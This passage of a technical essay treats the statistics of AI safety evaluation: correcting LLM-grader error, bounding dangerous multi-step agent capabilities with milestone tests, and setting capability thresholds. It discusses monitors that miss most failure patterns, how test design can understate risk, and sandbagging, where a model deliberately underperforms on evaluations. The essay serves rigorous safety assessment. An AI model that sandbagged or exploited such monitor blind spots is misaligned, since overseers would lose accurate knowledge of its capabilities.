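A stratum with no test data has no estimate to reweight. Suppose that 5% of the hazardous inputs in use are photographs of text, and the test contained none. Without further assumptions, the error rate on them can only be bounded at 100%, which adds 5 percentage points to the filter's miss rate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) instead sets the failure probability after t clean tests in a stratum to 1/(2 + t), the expected value under a uniform prior, and multiplies this by the stratum's share of use. An untested stratum is then assumed to fail half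 the time, so the photographs add 2.5 points. After 98 clean tests they would add only 0.05 points. If photographs later grow to 10% of use, keeping the risk at that level takes 198 clean tests in total, so the operator has to keep monitoring the usage profile. These figures are expected values, and for the strata with clean tests an upper bound would be about three times as high.

Dong and colleagues divide the input space much more finely, into 62,500 cells for a problem with only two input variables. Many cells contain no data, so nobody knows the right answer there. In those cells, they treat the classifier's most common answer as correct and count any other answer as an error. This works if the classifier is usually right in every cell, but a cell where it is consistently wrong gets an error rate of zero. They are more cautious about cells where the known examples have conflicting labels,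 and set the error rate there to 1.

Reweighting the strata cannot correct for differences between test inputs and real inputs within a stratum. If the test inputs in other languages were all machine translations and real attackers write their own, the estimate for that stratum is wrong. Reweighting also cannot correct the error that arises when a model detects tests and behaves differently in them.

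Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose discounting the whole result by the assessor's trust in the data to account for doubts that aren't specific to one stratum. They convert test counts into shares for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A detector that succeeds in 990 of 1,000 tests has an expected error rate of about 1.1%. If the assessor puts 90% trust in the data, the belief and disbelief shares are each multiplied by 0.9, and the remainder is added to uncertainty. Half of the uncertainty counts as error under the usual setting, so the expected error rate rises to 6%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 10% distrust, so the reliability of the result depends on the evidence for that number. Herd and Burton try to base it on other measurements, such as how much of the input space the data cover.

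### When the grader makes mistakes

Language models now grade much of the output of other language models. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable results that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

The table applies this to a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

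| True failure rate | Observed failure rate | Share of flagged cases that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |

If a grader wrongly marks 1% of acceptable results as failures, the measured failure rate will be about 1% whether the true rate is 0.1% or zero, so the measurement hardly distinguishes the two.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

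p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same correction in terms of true and false positive rates. The correction works well for common failures, but at a true failure rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity moves the corrected estimate to zero or to 0.2%. Measuring the specificity that precisely would take about 38,000 results that people had labeled acceptable. People could instead grade 3,000 runs directly and, if they found no failures, get a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

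Having people check every flagged case is usually better. In 10,000 runs with 10 true failures, this grader would flag about 109 cases, and a reviewer could pick out the 9 real ones. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failure the grader missed, so the analyst still has to divide the confirmed rate by the grader's sensitivity.

The same division applies when a test finds no failures. If a grader finds none in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% only if the grader would have caught every failure. At 80% sensitivity the bound is 1.2%, and at 20% it is 5%. The sensitivity is also an estimate, so its uncertainty raises the bound further. If the grader caught 8 of 10 known failures, exact intervals for the sensitivity and the rate of detected failures give a bound of 2.8%.

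Low sensitivity does occur in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model grader that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% gives no bound on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the cases. The one-in-five figure refers to kinds of failure, not single replies, so an analyst can't insert it directly into the formula.

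*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the labelled cases used to measure the grader. Grading millions more outputs removes only the uncertainty that comes from the test. When failures are rare, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so the labelling effort should go mainly to acceptable outputs. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which is risky for very small counts. An analyst who needs an upper bound can instead calculate the failure rate using the worst ends of exact intervals: the highest observed rate, the highest specificity and the lowest sensitivity.

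*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses resampling. A language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. This is adequate for a common event, but not for a rare one. The 3 errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 9%, so a lower observed rate could consist entirely of false alarms. If the model had made no errors on those 94 pairs, the resampling would have treated its specificity as perfect.

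A grader measured on one model's outputs may perform differently on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tracks J, the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Because the correction divides by J, the error from any mismatch grows as J shrinks. In one comparison, reusing a grader's measured accuracy across two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, which means labelling new cases whenever the model changes.

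Sometimes even people can't agree whether a case was a failure. An evaluator can then apply Salako and Muhammad's rule for failures of unknown type, calculating the confidence for each possible verdict and using the lowest.

### What doubt does to a claim

Some doubts can't be measured in this way. The analyst may have left out a pathway to harm, or the software that ran the tests may have a bug. Bishop and colleagues show how much such doubt can matter. Their worst case, which turned 95% confidence in a 1% failure rate into a failure probability of nearly 6%, has a general form. If the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, the worst prior puts that confidence at a rate of y and the remaining x at certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

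(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With y = 0.0001 and 1% doubt, this is 0.0101, so the assessor can defend a failure probability no lower than about 1%. Strengthening the claim to one in a million with the same doubt would leave it at about 1%. To defend 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the claim.

Tests without a failure reduce this figure quickly. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.0105 before testing. It falls to 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure, because a system that nearly always fails would not have passed them.

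But more clean tests reduce only doubt about the system, because the calculation assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. If the 1% is doubt about whether the tests could reveal a failure at all, a clean result is just as likely whether or not the doubt is justified, so the 1% stays at 1% however many clean tests follow.

### Carrying claims and doubts to the whole system

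Bishop and colleagues wanted a single cautious number for each subsystem that engineers could use in the safety case for a whole plant. Engineers had reasoned informally that if they were fairly sure of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain, and the formula shows when that is justified.

The single number works for adding up failure probabilities for one demand, but it can mislead in other calculations. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a filter's miss rate is below 0.001 and equally confident about a reviewer's. The formula gives 0.011 for each. If the filter and the reviewer miss inputs independently, multiplying these gives a joint miss probability of 0.00012 for the next hazardous input. But one mistake, such as a faulty grader in both tests, could make both claims false. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that neither safeguard works, and the joint probability is 0.01,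 more than 80 times higher.

Over a long exposure, using the single number overstates the risk instead. Applying 0.00012 to 10,000 hazardous inputs gives a 70% chance of at least one joint miss. This calculation treats the doubt as independent for each input, but the assessor is either right or wrong about the safeguards for the whole year. Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing the bound for a series of demands.

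A better method keeps each claim separate from its doubt until the end. If both claims hold, the joint miss rate is at most one in a million, and the chance of a miss in the year is at most about 1%. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 2%, even if the doubts have a common cause, so the probability of harm in the year is at most about 3%. In general, the analyst puts the claimed bounds into the system's formula and then adds all the doubts to the result. The analyst also adds any doubt about the formula itself, including the assumption that misses are independent.

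### Putting probabilities on a safety case

Barrett and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to an argument made in words. One part of their safety case on AI and cyberattacks claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day. For illustration, they assign these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

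Multiplying the confidence in each of the three claims gives 43%. Adding up the doubts (0.4, 0.1 and 0.2) and subtracting the total from 1 gives 30%. The argument also contains four supporting claims, for example that the evidence is relevant and that the three time limits together are enough. With these included, the product falls to 20% and the sum of doubts exceeds 1, so the lower bound on confidence is zero. Only the product assumes that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts is a Bonferroni bound and holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence.

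To estimate the probabilities of individual claims, Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. They argue that others can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. That makes the estimates easier to check but no more accurate, and agreement within the panel is weak evidence that an estimate is right when language models tend to make the same errors.

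### Should arguments carry numbers at all?

Barrett and colleagues present much of the case against the method they use. The probabilities are subjective, and multiplying them penalises careful work. If an author replaces one step held with 95% confidence by five smaller steps at 98% each, the total falls to about 90%, even if the longer argument is easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, allow assessors to compensate by adjusting the result by hand, but the adjustment is also subjective. They recommend such figures mainly for less critical systems. New kinds of attack are another problem, because nobody can assign a well-founded probability to an event that nobody has yet imagined.

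Some methods avoid probabilities. Herd and Burton describe one that lists the possible objections to a claim and reports how many the developers have answered, such as three out of five. The result is not a 60% probability, so an analyst can't combine it with a measured error rate.

Barrett and colleagues reply that estimating the probabilities improves a safety case even when the total is unreliable, because it shows which doubts matter most and where more evidence would help. They also suggest supporting a claim with two arguments of different kinds. If either argument is enough to support the claim, confidence need not fall with every addition to the case. Bishop and colleagues point out that a regulator who approves a system has decided that confidence is high enough, whether or not anyone states a figure. After the Sizewell B reactor received its licence, members of a British study group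 suggested that developers should have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

The objections are strong against using a figure such as 95% as a pass mark for a whole safety case, but weaker against using a rough figure to limit what the test statistics can support. To set that limit, the assessor needs only the order of magnitude of the doubt. Two reviewers may disagree over whether the chance of a serious flaw in the tests is 1% or 5%, but in either case the tests can't justify a failure probability of one in ten thousand.

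## Bounding a dangerous multi-step task when every test run failed

Before releasing an AI model, a developer may want to know how likely it is to complete a dangerous task with many steps, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Often the model fails every test run, in which case the zero-failure bound can be applied to successes instead of failures. If the model fails all 40 runs of the whole task, the developer can be 97.5% confident that it succeeds less than 8.8% of the time. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take nearly 37,000 failed runs, each of which could take hours.

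Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, introduced a cheaper approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method has four steps:

1. Split the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order.
2. Prepare a starting state for each milestone, as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones.
3. Run the agent several times from each starting state and estimate how often it passes that milestone.
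4. Multiply the estimates.

The probability that an agent completes a task with k milestones in one uninterrupted run is p₁p₂…pₖ, where pᵢ is the probability that it passes milestone i from that milestone's starting state.

Testing each milestone separately gets more information from each run. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time. About 90 of 100 full runs end at the first milestone and give no information about the second. Running 100 tests at each milestone instead gives an estimate with about a fifth of the variance of one from 100 full runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that splitting a task into necessary milestones almost always reduces the variance of the estimate.

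One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Using a uniform prior for each milestone's probability of success, Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% credible bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a complete trial succeeds. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are useful for studying the method but not for judging current models.

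### Campaigns and reset rules

The bound of one in 2,700 covers a single trial, but an agent in use can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore bound the risk of a campaign, which is a series of up to B attempts. Each attempt is one try at one milestone. The risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt destroys:

- Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning.
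- Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.
- With checkpoints, a failure sends the agent back to the last point at which it saved its progress.

Under full reset, the agent finishes only if it passes all k milestones in a row. This winning run can end at attempt k at the earliest and attempt B at the latest, so it has B − k + 1 possible positions. The probability of a winning run at any one position is at most p₁p₂…pₖ. Adding up the positions gives

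chance of completion ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ

Under full retention, the k successes can come at any k of the B attempts, with failures in between. There are C(B, k) = B!/(k!(B − k)!) ways to choose those attempts, so

chance of completion ≤ C(B, k) × p₁p₂…pₖ

For *k* = 4 milestones and *B* = 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 under full reset and about 3.9 million under full retention. If checkpoints divide the task into *a* segments, the multiplier is C(*B* − *k* + *a*, *a*), so two segments of two milestones each give 4,753.

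Both derivations assume that the chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than the probability pᵢ that applied in the tests, whatever has happened so far in the campaign. They do not assume that attempts are independent.

### How long a campaign the forty failures cover

To use these bounds, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues had to turn the forty failures into a limit on the four probabilities. They considered every combination that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time:

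[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰ ≥ 0.025

Among these combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is highest when all four probabilities are 8.8%. It is then about 0.00006, or one in 16,600.

This confidence bound is much lower than the credible bound of one in 2,700 because a uniform prior puts a lot of weight on high success probabilities at each milestone, and ten failures don't remove all of that weight. The two bounds are different kinds of statement, so neither is a correction of the other.

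Suppose the chance of completing the task during the campaign must be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Under full reset, (B − 3) × 0.00006 stays within 1% up to B = 169. The true limit is slightly higher because the formula lets a winning run start at any attempt, but one can start only at the beginning of the campaign or just after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that divided the possible combinations of probabilities into about 1.3 million boxes and showed that the risk stays below 1% in every box. At 186 attempts, a success probability of 8.8% on each of the four steps gives a risk just above 1%.

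Under full retention, the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time and keeps its progress has a 0.8% chance of finishing within 10 attempts, a 1.2% chance within 11, and a more than 99.9% chance within 169.

The unit also matters. Under full reset, the record covers 166 complete trials of one to four attempts each.

Full retention is usually the more realistic assumption for an agent working on a computer, since the files it writes and the accounts it opens remain after a failure. An assessor who claims 169 attempts should identify what enforces the reset, such as a test environment that deletes everything after each failed attempt.

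The table gives the number of attempts covered for each test design, at 97.5% confidence. The full-reset figures come from the formula above.

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Highest tolerable chance of completion | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
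| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

The number of milestones has a suspiciously large effect. Sixty failures spread over six milestones cover 222,455 attempts under full reset, while sixty spread over four cover only about 790. An evaluator could therefore get a far better result by splitting the same task into more milestones. That is legitimate only if passing one milestone doesn't make success at the next more likely than it was in the tests. Two halves of a single programming job probably don't meet this condition, because an agent that can do the first half can often do the second.

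### Dividing the tests among milestones

If evaluators divide N failed runs equally among m milestones and leave the others untested, the confidence bound for one complete trial is

(1 − α^(1/N))ᵐ

With forty runs and α = 0.025, the expression in brackets is 8.8%. Splitting the runs evenly across all four milestones gives a bound of 8.8% to the fourth power, or one in 16,600. Testing only two gives one in 129, since the agent might always pass the other two. An uneven split also weakens the bound, to about one in 1,800 with 31 runs at one milestone and 3 at each of the others.

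Under full retention, splitting the tests equally among milestones is best at every campaign length. Under full reset, an equal split is best only in the limit of long campaigns and rare successes, but the best split for a short campaign can be nearly equal. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues with two milestones and three attempts, the first milestone should get 48.65% of the tests.

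When a task has checkpoints, some milestones may need almost no tests. Suppose a task has three milestones, then a checkpoint, then one more milestone, and the agent passes each with probability 1%. The last milestone takes about 100 attempts on average, while the first three, which the agent must pass in a row, take about a million. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, an agent that reaches the last milestone in time will almost certainly pass it, so testing it hardly lowers the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in segments that the agent is unlikely to complete within the campaign. If the campaign is only about twice as long as the last milestone takes on average, that milestone should get roughly half as many tests as each of the others.

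Evaluators can leave out scripted steps that always succeed, but should count the attempts those steps use up. In one example under full reset, only the second, third and fourth of a task's six steps are uncertain, so every failure wastes at least two attempts. Counting those attempts reduces the tests needed to cover 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

The reset rule has a much larger effect on the number of runs needed. For a four-milestone task and a campaign of 1,000 attempts, bounding the risk at 1% with 97.5% confidence takes 64 failed runs under the full-reset formula and 5,264 under the full-retention formula. The guarantee applies only if evaluators fix the design in advance and every run fails; if any run succeeds, they need a different calculation.

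### Prepared states and real ones

The bounds assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state. They still hold if the prepared state makes the milestone easier, because the tests then overstate the danger, but they can fail if it makes the milestone harder. Evaluators can't detect this failure from the tests alone.

Prepared states often contain fewer errors than the states a model reaches on its own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) asked language models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. An evaluator who starts such a model from an error-free history will therefore tend to overestimate its ability. However, earlier mistakes did not affect models that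 reason at length before answering, so evaluators can't rely on this overestimate as a safety margin with newer systems.

A prepared state can also make a milestone harder. If a person wrote the code for the earlier milestones, the agent has to work out what that code does, whereas an agent that had written it would have its own notes. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs at the previous one, which is impossible when every run has failed.

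In a few tasks, the prepared states match the real ones exactly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Researchers know the correct position before every move, so they can estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of moves and use it to predict the result of a full run. They have no equivalent list of correct states for a dangerous task on the open internet.

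### Other routes to the goal

Multiplying the milestone probabilities leaves out any route that skips or reorders milestones. Højmark and colleagues measured how much this matters on ten tasks, such as fixing a program or following clues through a series of folders. They ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o 100 times on each whole task and 100 times at each milestone, then compared the results under two grading rules.

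When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the observed success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, each time above it.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Observed success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
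| Calculate a marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Follow clues through folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |

Some of the seven misses, like the one on the marathon task, are small enough to be chance, since the observed rates also come from only 100 runs, but the larger ones are not. The first task in the table is the most worrying for safety work because its success rate is closest to those in dangerous-capability tests, and the observed rate was ten times the upper end of the interval. It was also the only task whose rate fell outside the interval under the stricter grading, so other routes can't fully explain the miss.

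These tasks were highly sequential, which should have favoured the method. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on open-ended work, such as debugging a large program, where any of several problems could be tackled first. An assessor who knows of another route can treat it as a separate chain and add its bound to the total, but the total still won't cover routes nobody has thought of.

Phuong and colleagues had another method for milestones that the agent never passes. At each step, a human expert looks through the model's possible next actions, from most to least probable, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the estimated probability of success is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even an easy step, where the first action is good, halves the estimate. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, an agent that completed a simple doubling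 task 96% of the time got an estimate of 0.4%, which is what eight halvings give. The method underestimated success on all ten tasks, so it can't support an upper bound.

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to research on sampling rare events instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, a method from that field, which replaces milestones with a series of increasing severity thresholds. The algorithm sets each threshold so that a fixed share of the current samples passes it, then draws new samples from beyond that threshold. A run cannot skip a threshold, because any behaviour extreme enough to pass the last one has also passed the earlier ones. But the method needs a score that shows how close each run came to the dangerous result, and it produces an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

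### A cause that all attempts share

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which the multiplication fails even though the tests measure every milestone correctly. The task has two milestones, and the agent keeps its progress. In a share r of campaigns, a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails.

If each test started from a prepared state under fresh conditions, the measured success rate would be r at each milestone. For a campaign of two attempts, the formula gives a completion probability of r², but the true probability is r because the same campaigns succeed at both milestones. If r is 5%, the formula gives 0.25%, which is 20 times too low.

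This case violates the assumption that the chance of success stays under a cap whatever happened earlier. Once the agent has passed the first milestone, the hidden condition must be present and the next attempt is certain to succeed, so a limit on the average success rate at each milestone isn't enough to bound the risk of the whole task.

For the Gemini record, the same kind of cause would remove nearly all the benefit of the milestone method. Forty runs under fresh conditions would all fail at least 2.5% of the time for any r up to 8.8%. The record is therefore compatible with an 8.8% chance of finishing the task in the first four attempts, under either reset rule. Forty failures of the whole task would give the same bound. Similarly, tests of separate safeguards add little when the safeguards may fail on the same inputs. If the condition also stayed the same throughout testing, for example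 because a fault in the test environment blocked every run, the forty failures would provide no more evidence than one.

Every attempt in a campaign can use the same version of the model, and the version affects each attempt's chance of success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation that no model had finished before. A bound based on tests of the earlier version would not cover attempts with the newer one.

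If evaluators can identify a likely shared cause, they can set it to its most dangerous value in every test, such as by using the newest version of the AI model and the most effective known prompt. The formula then has to hold only under those conditions. For causes they can't identify, they can add a separate allowance to the final probability, as they would for any other doubt about the statistical model.

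### An agent that improves between attempts

An agent that remembers its failures may do better on the next attempt, and then the cap would also no longer hold. Small improvements compound over many steps. If an agent had to pass 32 equally difficult steps without a failure, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

Assessors can allow for improvement with a safety margin. If the agent might be up to c times as likely to pass each milestone in use as in the tests, the bound on completion rises by a factor of cᵏ. For a four-milestone task, doubling every probability raises the bound 16-fold. The forty failures then cover 13 attempts instead of 169 under full reset, and 5 instead of 10 under full retention.

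The same margin can allow for attackers who spend more on computing than the evaluators did. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt on its simulated attacks and expected a larger budget to improve their results further. A prepared run with a much smaller budget may fail only because the agent ran out of tokens.

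## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

When a model succeeds in some of its test runs, evaluators have to decide whether it succeeds often enough to have crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 40% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a new model completes 12 out of 40. The point estimate is 30%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 17% to 47%. Because that interval includes 40%, the developer can't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

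Real tests can be this small. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from AI-assisted hacking using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each.

### Who has to prove what

If the developer has to prove that the model is below the threshold, the test assumes a success rate of 40% or more. The developer can reject that assumption only if a model at exactly 40% would score this low at most 5% of the time. Such a model gets 12 or fewer successes 13% of the time, so the developer has to add the safeguards. If a regulator has to prove that the model is above the threshold, the regulator needs at least 22 successes, so the same 12 successes let the developer release the model without the safeguards.

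A model exactly at the capability threshold would be exempted from the safeguards 3.5% of the time if the developer bears the burden of proof, and 96% of the time if the regulator does.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule compares the point estimate with the threshold and clears the model if it succeeds in fewer than 40% of the runs. The upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and clears the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 40%. For 12 successes, that bound is about 44%.

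The expected-loss rule weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe both costs. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a risky release, while one that is too strict restricts useful models and may cost evaluators the trust they need when a real danger appears. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is L times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, the assessor should clear the model when

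L × P(rate is at least 40%) < P(rate is below 40%)

These probabilities require a prior. With a uniform prior, there is a 10.5% chance after 12 successes that the rate is at least 40%, so the rule clears the model if L is below about 8.5. The table uses L = 10, which is above that limit.

| Rule | Most successes it allows in 40 runs | Verdict on 12 successes | Chance of clearing a model at exactly 40% | Chance of clearing a model at 35% |
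|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 15 | Clear | 44% | 69% |
| 95% upper bound | 10 | Don't clear | 3.5% | 12% |
| Expected loss, L = 10 | 11 | Don't clear | 7% | 21% |

With L = 1, the expected-loss rule allows 15 successes, the same as the point estimate. With L = 19, it allows 10, the same as the upper bound. A developer who relies on the point estimate therefore acts as if releasing a dangerous model were no worse than delaying a safe one. Few people would defend that assumption for a model that might help with mass-casualty weapons.

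If a model's true rate is exactly at the 40% threshold, its measured score is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The point-estimate rule therefore has about a one-half chance of wrongly clearing the model, however many runs the test includes.

### How many runs a clear answer takes

Under the upper-bound rule, a longer test mainly helps models that deserve to pass. A model with a true rate of 35% is five points below the line, but a test of 40 runs clears it only 12% of the time. If p₀ is the threshold and p₁ the model's true rate, the number of runs needed is roughly

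n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of clearance and 1.28 for a 90% chance. For the model at 35%, the formula gives about 580 runs for an 80% chance and 800 for a 90% chance. A model at 30% needs only about 140 for an 80% chance.

These runs should be on different tasks if the threshold concerns a whole kind of task. Running 40 tasks 15 times each also produces 600 results, but if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as 75 independent runs.

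### When the test draws out too little

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. If the evaluators do this badly, the model scores below its real ability. The confidence interval doesn't cover this error, because it describes the model's success rate under the evaluators' set-up, and an attacker may have a better set-up.

Suppose the threshold is a 40% success rate, and the model succeeds 30% of the time in the evaluators' set-up but 45% of the time with the best available tools. A longer test in the same set-up would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 180 successes in 600 runs, the 95% upper bound is 33%, so the developer would confidently clear a model that is above the threshold. Clearing the model is justified only if no realistic attacker could raise the success rate by more than about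 a fifth, from 33% to 40%. The developer needs separate evidence about attackers to show this.

Conditions that make a test cleaner can also lower the score. Gekker and colleagues give the example of disabling internet access so that a model can't look up a known vulnerability. Real attackers usually have internet access, so the test no longer represents the danger. A model may also score above its real ability because it saw the answer to a task in training.

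Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that weak elicitation may come from too little effort or from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Either would lower the estimated risk in every scenario that uses the scores. They expect that the probability of weak elicitation would outweigh every other input if their calculations included it.

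Under the expected-loss rule with L = 10, the assessor may clear a model only if the chance that it is over the line is below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If the score is low but the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the model is over the line and poor elicitation hid it, the assessor can't clear the model. More runs with the same set-up would not reduce that chance. The evaluators would have to improve the set-up, or show that further improvements no longer raise the score.

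### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) describes its capability thresholds in words. One covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy attaches no confidence level to this threshold, or to those for novel weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

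The thresholds also differ in where they place the burden of proof. The sabotage threshold applies when it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The automated research threshold applies when Anthropic determines that its models meet the definition. A model for which the evidence is inconclusive would therefore tend to cross the first threshold but not the second.

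An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That standard resembles the upper-bound rule but has no stated margin. In the hacking example, the margin depends on the number of runs. The upper-bound rule requires an observed rate of 25% or less with 40 runs, but 36.5% or less with 600.

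Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the same basic structure in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies set capability thresholds, assign safeguards to each threshold and test whether their models have reached it, but they don't set thresholds for the risk itself. Without a limit on risk, it is hard to say how small the chance of wrongly clearing a model should be.

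European law is no more specific about evidence. Levy and Perl point out that Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require developers of high-risk systems to document their risk management, accuracy and robustness, but do not specify what form the evidence must take. On that reading, neither article sets a confidence level. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues, the EU's separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic modelling of how harms could arise. They designed their method for the kinds of risk the Code lists.

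Gekker and colleagues argue that a threshold should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want any disputes about the definition settled before testing. A threshold with no confidence level leaves one such dispute unsettled, because two experts can accept the same 12 successes in 40 attempts and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

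### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it contains a number. A model can cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI capabilities progress at double the earlier rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

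METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the speed of research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues summarised these findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026.

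The point estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, but progress might be only 1.3 times as fast, or as much as three times. Anyone who had to prove that progress was below the threshold, or that it was above it, would therefore fail.

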